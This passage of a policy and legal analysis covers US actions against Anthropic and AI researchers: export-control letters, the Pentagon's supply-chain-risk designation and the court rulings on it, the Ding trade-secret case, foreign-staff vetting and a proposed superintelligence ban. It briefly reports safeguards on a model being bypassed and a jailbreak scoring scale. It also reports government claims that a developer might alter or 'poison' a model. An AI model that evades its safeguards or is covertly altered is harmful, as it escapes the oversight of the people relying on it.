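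Legion asked the court to throw out the order and planned to request an injunction. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. This was probably its best approach, because Congress has exempted most decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A challenger therefore can't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable or unexplained. It has to show that the department had no power to make the decision or that the decision was unconstitutional.

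The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open, and the government can keep it open, because a restriction that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can decide whether it was legal.

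### Voluntary review and a secret test

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, issued ten days before the letter, took a much gentler approach by setting up a voluntary review. It asks developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to R&D World (2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

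The order leaves the administration to define "covered frontier model". Officials decide whether a model is covered by measuring its hacking ability with a classified benchmark. Small models and cheap open-weight models fall below the threshold for now, but developers can't work out the threshold themselves. Patrick Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) that many details of the review process were still confidential two months later.

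There are decent reasons to keep the questions on a test like this secret. If they were public, developers could train their models on them and the scores would mean little. The questions might also reveal which vulnerabilities the government knows about. But these reasons don't apply to the score that triggers a review or to what happens when a model reaches it, so the government could publish both and still keep the questions secret.

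Under the Diffusion Rule, any developer could count the operations used to train a model and compare the total with 10^26, but that total was a poor indicator of whether the model could hack into a bank. A secret test of hacking ability probably measures the danger much better, though the public has to take the government's word for the result.

As a compromise, the Mayer Brown lawyers suggest using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that officials want to control before they have worked out a permanent entry. The bureau could use it to publish the technical features that worry it, so that every developer would know them in advance. Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with,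 how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

A shared scale would be useful, but Anthropic helped to write this one, and the first criterion would have given the Amazon jailbreak a low score if Anthropic's tests are right. That score would clear Anthropic of the accusation against it, so someone with less at stake should probably decide the final version. Anthropic wants Congress to turn the rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers.

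It is also unclear how voluntary the review is now. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials for about ten weeks around the time they developed the June order, but it received the letter anyway. Another company deciding whether to take part will still reasonably assume that refusing could make a letter more likely.

### The powers still in force

As of early December 2026, no published export rule specifically requires a licence for model weights, and the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have been lifted. But the Commerce Department still has both of the powers that Lutnick cited. It didn't have to give up its reading of those powers to lift the controls, and no court has rejected that reading, so it could send a similar letter to another company. The November rule also lets it tell individual companies that they need a licence to send specified items to particular people or places.

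That rule also committed the bureau more firmly to the position that export controls can cover remote access, at least for chips. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has clear authority for all of it. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

These powers are weakest against open-weight models. Once a company has posted its weights, a letter probably cannot control them, because published technology is exempt. A letter sent before publication would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. Anthropic could make neither argument, since it had never planned to publish the weights of either model.

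## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created with saboteurs and foreign spies in mind. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic wouldn't let the military use Claude for everything the law allows, not that Claude was too powerful or too easy to misuse. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June.

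### Two statutes

A supply-chain risk is usually the danger that someone will tamper with a product before the buyer gets it, for example by hiding malicious code in a router. Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses this risk, and the Pentagon has used both against Anthropic.

Section 3252 of title 10 applies only to the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Congress passed it because a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Before excluding a supplier,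 the Secretary of Defense must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and explain the decision to Congress.

Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress passed a year after the government ordered its agencies to remove the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. Civilian agencies can use it too, though Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used. Its definition of supply-chain risk refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product, instead of to an adversary. An excluded company has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

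Neither statute restricts the company's employees personally, but the company loses defence sales, and other contractors may have to remove its products from their work for the Pentagon.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it relied on the contract to enforce these limits.

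In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new contract clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to obey the law wouldn't be enough, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

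Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and didn't say the models were insecure, but he gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

### Could the government compel an AI company?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison. President Trump invoked the Act in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on the training of very large models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

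The Act would easily apply if the Pentagon only wanted Anthropic to serve it first. It is much less clear that officials could use it to remove Anthropic's limits on how Claude is used. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a new product, and the government could have answered that it wanted the existing model under a different contract.

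That answer would fail if the model refused the work, because Anthropic's engineers would then have to retrain it. They might object that the government was forcing them to build something they considered dangerous, though the Act compels companies, and the engineers could presumably resign. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

### Two posts and a four-page memo

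On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help.

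About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

The official justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. The memo was dated 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

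### The military's need for unrestricted tools

Even if Anthropic would never sabotage anything, the Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier that accepts all lawful uses. Commanders can't rely on software if its maker may object during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

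Hegseth also had the democratic argument that voters can remove a President but not the head of an AI company, and that Congress can ban a type of surveillance. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military depends on. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

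These are strong reasons to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with that switch. The government replied that ending its own contracts wouldn't deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. That is a reasonable concern, but Michael's memo didn't mention it, and ordinary procurement rules already let the government keep a barred company out of many subcontracts.

### The ruling in San Francisco

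Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude.

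On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin didn't believe this, partly because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised the company.

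She also held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond first. Its response could have corrected a serious mistake in the memo, which said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version. Government lawyers dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

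Lin pointed out that the D.C. Circuit generally requires the government to notify even groups it plans to designate as terrorist organizations and give them the unclassified evidence, unless it shows that it must act urgently. She saw no principled reason to treat a section 3252 designation differently.

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Michael wrote the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence, and the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

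But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

By contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June.

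On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support". He noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

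The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims against this designation, but said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the other case. The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than they seem to, because a company can "manipulate" its product without being an "adversary". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

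The majority's reading could reach far beyond Anthropic. All large AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. If an openly disclosed refusal can count as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate almost any of them when its model refuses a task officials consider necessary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the statute against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

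The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government or revive Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Neither court decided whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons, or whether any particular surveillance programme would be lawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

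### A penalty for limits on use

The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Hegseth had wanted more access to Claude, and the government kept seeking Anthropic's help after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun using the model. The designation is very different from classing AI as a weapon, where the government's concern is what the technology can do.

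The June export order, by contrast, apparently came about because someone bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Within four months, the government had therefore penalised the same company for restricting the military too much and the public too little. These positions are consistent if the government thinks that it, not the developer, should decide who may use a powerful model and for what. But they leave an engineer who designs a model's refusals with little idea of which ones might get her employer penalised.

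### Effects on contractors and other laboratories

The designation and the two posts hurt Anthropic's business before Lin blocked them. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. Because of Lin's injunction, this estimate could not be tested.

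Contractors had to work out whether Claude had been used in making products they were already selling to the government. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. The section 4713 designation still applies, so National Law Review advises defence contractors to keep checking for direct and indirect uses of Claude, and to be careful about what they certify to customers.

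There is little evidence that other laboratories changed their conduct because of the designation. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was criticising a direct competitor. The deal shows that OpenAI was willing to take the work, but it does not show that OpenAI gave up limits it would otherwise have kept. Hegseth had already told Amodei on 24 February that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's January order probably puts more pressure on other laboratories than the designation does, because it applies to every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon.

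Some OpenAI and Google employees took Anthropic's side and filed a brief in the Washington case in their personal capacities. In Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about AI's risks. This was a prediction, and the effect would be hard to measure, because a company that drops a restriction or decides not to criticise the Pentagon has no reason to announce it.

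## Vetting, prosecution and travel limits for AI researchers

Anthropic could rely on lawyers and revenue from other customers in its dispute with the Pentagon. A researcher whom a government considers a security risk has far fewer resources and may never learn why she is under suspicion. In the United States, the best-documented case involving an AI engineer is an ordinary criminal prosecution, in which the government had to show its evidence.

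### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Linwei Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 to study. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he became a permanent resident in 2021.

In May 2022 Ding began copying text from internal Google documents into the notes app on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, over roughly a year. They included trade secrets about Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found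 Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The Wire China reports that Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, in the month the uploads began. Rongshu soon offered him the post of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing systems on that scale. He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said he had an intern swipe his badge at the office while he was in China, and set up an email account in a Google vice-president's name to give himself a reference.

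In early December 2023, a Google investigator who knew of only 66 uploaded files had Ding sign a statement that he had deleted anything confidential, then closed the case. Three weeks later, Google checked its logs again after a tip about his presentation in Beijing, and it went to the FBI.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they widened the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Each theft count carries up to ten years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15. To convict him of espionage, prosecutors must also prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

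The defence argued that Ding had kept notes to remember his own work, and that Google had hardly treated the documents as secret. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports his lawyers' claim that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. The jury still convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, after deliberating for three hours.

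Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions in August. He had ruled before the trial that the charges didn't require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors based the charges on uploads that ended in April 2023, while much of their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

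At sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria called the same conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had wanted 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding's lawyers said he might also be deported. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

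Ding was prosecuted for his conduct. He could test the evidence in public, and a judge overturned the espionage convictions because the government hadn't proved them. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that only the espionage charges had made the case geopolitical, because a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

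The companies linked to Ding had no such procedure. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan for allegedly taking part in the theft or benefiting from it, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It also sanctioned the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which it said had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus replied that it never invested in Zhisuan and had no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The Wire China's account of the trial says Ding signed an agreement giving MiraclePlus a 7% stake, though that doesn't prove any money was paid.

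### The China Initiative

The Justice Department had earlier tried organising enforcement around a country rather than a type of conduct. In November 2018 it launched the China Initiative to find and prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage on China's behalf. The programme also looked for what officials called "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in university laboratories.

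The department never published a full list of cases or defined what counted as one. *MIT Technology Review* therefore built its own database, which in December 2021 listed 77 cases with 148 defendants. About 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of trade-secret theft or economic espionage, while 23 concerned research integrity, mostly allegations that academics had failed to disclose links to China on forms.

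About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, and many of the others were awaiting trial or living outside the United States. The initiative also caught spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was sentenced to 20 years in prison after a jury convicted him of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. Prosecutors did much worse in the research-integrity cases, and the two best known collapsed.

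In February 2020 the FBI arrested Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen who researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. NASA may not fund joint work with Chinese institutions, and prosecutors accused Hu of defrauding it by hiding a part-time post at a university in Beijing. At the trial an FBI agent admitted he had wrongly told Hu's employer that Hu had links to the Chinese military. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu of every charge. By then he had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job, though the university later rehired him.

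Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an American citizen, was arrested in January 2021. The government alleged that he had concealed Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant, but it did not accuse him of passing on secrets. A year later prosecutors dropped the case after learning from the department that its forms hadn't required him to disclose the affiliations.

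The US Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful impression that the department needed less reason to suspect people with ties to China. The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to revive a version of the programme, but the bill didn't become law.

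To measure the damage, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They published the results in *Caught in the Crossfire* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). Of all respondents, 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research and 61% had thought about leaving the country, yet 89% said they would like to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them.

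The percentages probably overstate the fear somewhat, because respondents chose whether to take part and worried people have more reason to answer. There is also no comparable survey from before 2018, so the effect of the prosecutions is hard to separate from that of the hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic. Even if the true rates were half as high, they would be a serious drawback for a programme meant to protect American research. Officials should worry most about the figure on grants, because a scientist who avoids federal money also avoids the disclosure rules that come with it.

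### Excluding foreign staff or vetting them

Frontier AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, studied researchers who had papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Among those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States.

The Trump administration has sent AI researchers mixed signals. In early June 2026 the President signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and spies faster. One clause gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships might include sharing threat intelligence, securing data centres and helping with "personnel vetting".

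The clause creates no duty for companies or their staff. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the partnerships as voluntary. But the company decides whether to join, and an engineer whose employer does may have to accept the check or lose her job. The memorandum itself doesn't specify whom agencies would vet, what would count against them or how they could contest a result. It ends with a standard provision that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

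Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* relays a report by The Information that officials had also floated the harsher idea of barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but left it out of the executive order of 2 June because industry objected. No official has published such a proposal, so it is best treated as a press report. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had much the same effect on the company's foreign staff for two weeks.

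The Newswire piece reprints the opening of *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who had earlier argued that a model's answers can themselves be export-controlled. They want the government to publish a clear framework for vetting foreign staff according to risk, so that laboratories can keep recruiting abroad. They worry most about employees with access to unreleased models, weights, source code and safety evaluations.

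Vetting of this kind would be much better than a ban. A Canadian who works on the billing system would need little checking, while a colleague who can copy an unreleased model's weights would need a lot. Publishing the criteria would also let people know in advance what might count against them.

A framework for "foreign persons" would not have covered Ding. He got his green card in 2021 and began uploading files in 2022, so the deemed-export rule didn't apply to him during the theft. A background check when Google hired him in 2019 would probably have found nothing either, because his first known contact with the Chinese recruiter was in 2020. Google could have stopped him much earlier by monitoring for engineers who upload hundreds of files to a personal account, which works on everyone, including American citizens.

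### How clearance-style vetting works, and how to contest it

If the government helped to vet AI staff, it would probably borrow from the security clearance process. An applicant fills in a form of more than a hundred pages about her relatives, homes, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check her answers against records and interview people who know her. Officials then weigh the results under 13 guidelines. They may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so they resolve doubts against the applicant. Automated checks of criminal and financial records continue for as long as she holds the clearance.

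The foreign influence guideline would matter most at an AI company. Chinese officials might be able to pressure an engineer through her parents in Shanghai, even though she has done nothing wrong and can't change the situation. Applicants can argue that their ties to the United States are stronger, and many succeed.

Employees of defence contractors have had some protection since *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an engineer and company executive, lost his clearance and then his job because of statements by informants he never met. The Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Pentagon to revoke his clearance without letting him confront them. President Eisenhower responded with an executive order the next year. A contractor's employee who faces refusal of a clearance now normally gets written reasons, a hearing before an administrative judge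 and an appeal to a board. She can usually question witnesses, but the order allows exceptions for secret sources. Courts won't review the final judgment about risk, as the Supreme Court held in *Egan*, but they can hear claims that officials violated the Constitution.

These procedures are better than the ones Oppenheimer faced in 1954, but most foreign AI researchers couldn't use them because normally only American citizens can hold a clearance. The government can give foreigners with rare skills limited access to specified secrets, but it seldom does. The FBI checks on biologists who handle dangerous pathogens are a closer model, since most foreign citizens can apply and applicants can appeal in writing.

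If intelligence agencies informally help AI companies vet their staff, an engineer who loses access could have no way to appeal. Suppose an agency tells a company that it has concerns about her, and the company takes away her access. She can't sue the company for denying her due process, because the Constitution's guarantee applies only to governments. The agency can answer that it only shared information and that her employer made the decision. If the company had bought a report from a background-check firm, federal law would generally require it to give her a copy before acting on the report, but an informal warning from an agency doesn't trigger that requirement.

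US discrimination law would give a foreign researcher some protection. Most employers may not discriminate by national origin, whatever visa a worker holds, except in jobs that require a security clearance under a statute or executive order. A separate rule against discrimination by citizenship status protects citizens, refugees and most permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Companies can break this rule while trying to obey export law. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had unlawfully required permanent residents to produce foreign passports.

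### How much security vetting would buy

A single employee who copied a frontier model's weights might give a rival government the result of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese efforts to recruit insiders are well documented. The American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025) says China has sponsored employees who pass sensitive information to Chinese entities, and Chinese state-owned companies have used firms inside the United States to hire people with trade secrets.

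A company may also spend too little on preventing this, because part of the harm would fall on the public. RAND reviewed security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries for lessons about AI laboratories. It found that oversight bodies had created those rules because they believed market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate safeguards. By the same reasoning, voluntary vetting may fail at the companies that need it most.

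This is a good argument for controlling access to weights, but a weaker one for screening by nationality. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, and no public evidence shows that a foreign employee has stolen a frontier model's weights for a government. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on machines that block large transfers and by requiring two people to approve any copy. These measures also work against a citizen with debts or a grudge, or a hacker who has stolen an employee's password. Vetting is useful for the few people who could get around them.

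Exclusion would also send knowledge abroad. An engineer who can't work on the newest model in San Francisco can take what she remembers to a laboratory in Beijing, and trade-secret law doesn't stop her from using her general skills there. The United States lost expertise this way in the 1950s, when it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of Communism. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him leave for China, where he went on to lead the country's missile programme.

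Secrecy is the hardest part to fix. Officials may know that a foreign agency has approached an engineer only because they have a source inside that agency, and telling her could get the source killed. British courts sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer to challenge secret evidence for a person who can't see it. Once the lawyer has seen the evidence, he or she generally can't discuss it with the engineer, who may then be unable to supply the innocent explanation. This is still considerably better than having nobody question the evidence.

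### The United Kingdom's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

Britain already vets foreign researchers by subject. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, many foreign citizens need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for postgraduate study or research in sensitive fields. The scheme was originally meant to keep students from acquiring knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. The government extended it to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to researchers in 2021.

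Applicants describe their project and list their past studies, jobs, publications, funding and referees. The certificate covers one course or post at one institution, and they may need a new one if their research changes. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allied countries are exempt whatever their history, so an Indian student would be checked for a doctorate that an American could start without a check.

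The list of subjects for research degrees includes artificial intelligence and computer science, so a Chinese student needs a certificate even for a thesis with no obvious military use. The requirement applies much less consistently to people at the companies that build frontier models. Someone on a Skilled Worker visa needs a certificate only if the job is in certain official occupation categories and involves doctoral-level research in a listed subject. The Global Talent visa, which suits leading researchers, generally doesn't require one for work. Britain may therefore check a doctoral student working on a small model more closely than a senior scientist with access to the weights of a large one.

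A refused applicant can ask the Foreign Office to reconsider but can't appeal to an independent tribunal. She could ask a court to decide whether the refusal was lawful, but this process, called judicial review, is expensive for someone who hasn't yet arrived in the country, and the reasons for a refusal are usually brief.

*The Guardian* reported in 2023 that the scheme had turned away 1,104 scientists and postgraduate students in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Some of this increase must come from the rules being widened to cover more subjects and more people. The totals don't show how many of those refused were a danger, and outsiders have no way to check.

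### China's limits on its own AI staff

Chinese officials worry about losing AI researchers, while American officials worry about Chinese researchers coming in. Much less is certain about China's restrictions, because its government rarely announces those it places on individuals.

China's exit and entry law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they decide that their departure could endanger national security or interests. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, gives the state security authorities a similar power over people who might harm national security once abroad. Neither law mentions AI, but both are broad enough to cover an engineer who knows how a leading model was trained. People often discover an exit ban only when they reach the border.

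Press reports are the main source on how Chinese officials have used these powers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Its unnamed sources said officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. China believes this happened in 2018, when Canada detained Meng Wanzhou of Huawei at the United States' request. Those who had to visit the United States were supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. The newspaper described the instructions as guidance, not a ban.

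In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, which makes China's best-known open-weight models, had handed their passports to its parent company, High-Flyer, and couldn't travel freely. It isn't clear whether the government ordered this. Chinese state bodies have long held the passports of officials and senior staff, but extending the practice to a private company's engineers would be a considerable expansion.

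The clearest reported limit on leaving a country involves Manus, an AI start-up that Chinese engineers founded and later moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese law. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that officials had called two of the founders to a meeting in Beijing and told them not to leave the country during the review. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April. The government announced the review and the prohibition publicly, but the account of the travel ban comes from the newspaper's sources.

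China's security case is similar to America's, since a foreign company can acquire an engineer's know-how by hiring her. But a travel limit is broader than vetting, because it restricts people for what they know even if nobody doubts their loyalty. It may also defeat its purpose. Ambitious Chinese engineers who expect to lose their passports if they succeed at home have a reason to emigrate early, and foreign investors have a reason to want founders out of China before funding them.

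A Chinese researcher at an American laboratory can face both American vetting and Chinese travel limits. If she visits her parents in China, her employer may ask whether anyone approached her, and Chinese officials may ask what she works on or stop her from returning to the United States. Even if she stays away for years, her relatives in China will still appear on an American vetting form.

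## Bills that would make building superintelligence a crime

A bill now before Congress would make building the most capable AI systems a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Senate version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Sanders had announced the plan three weeks earlier, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

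### What the bill bans

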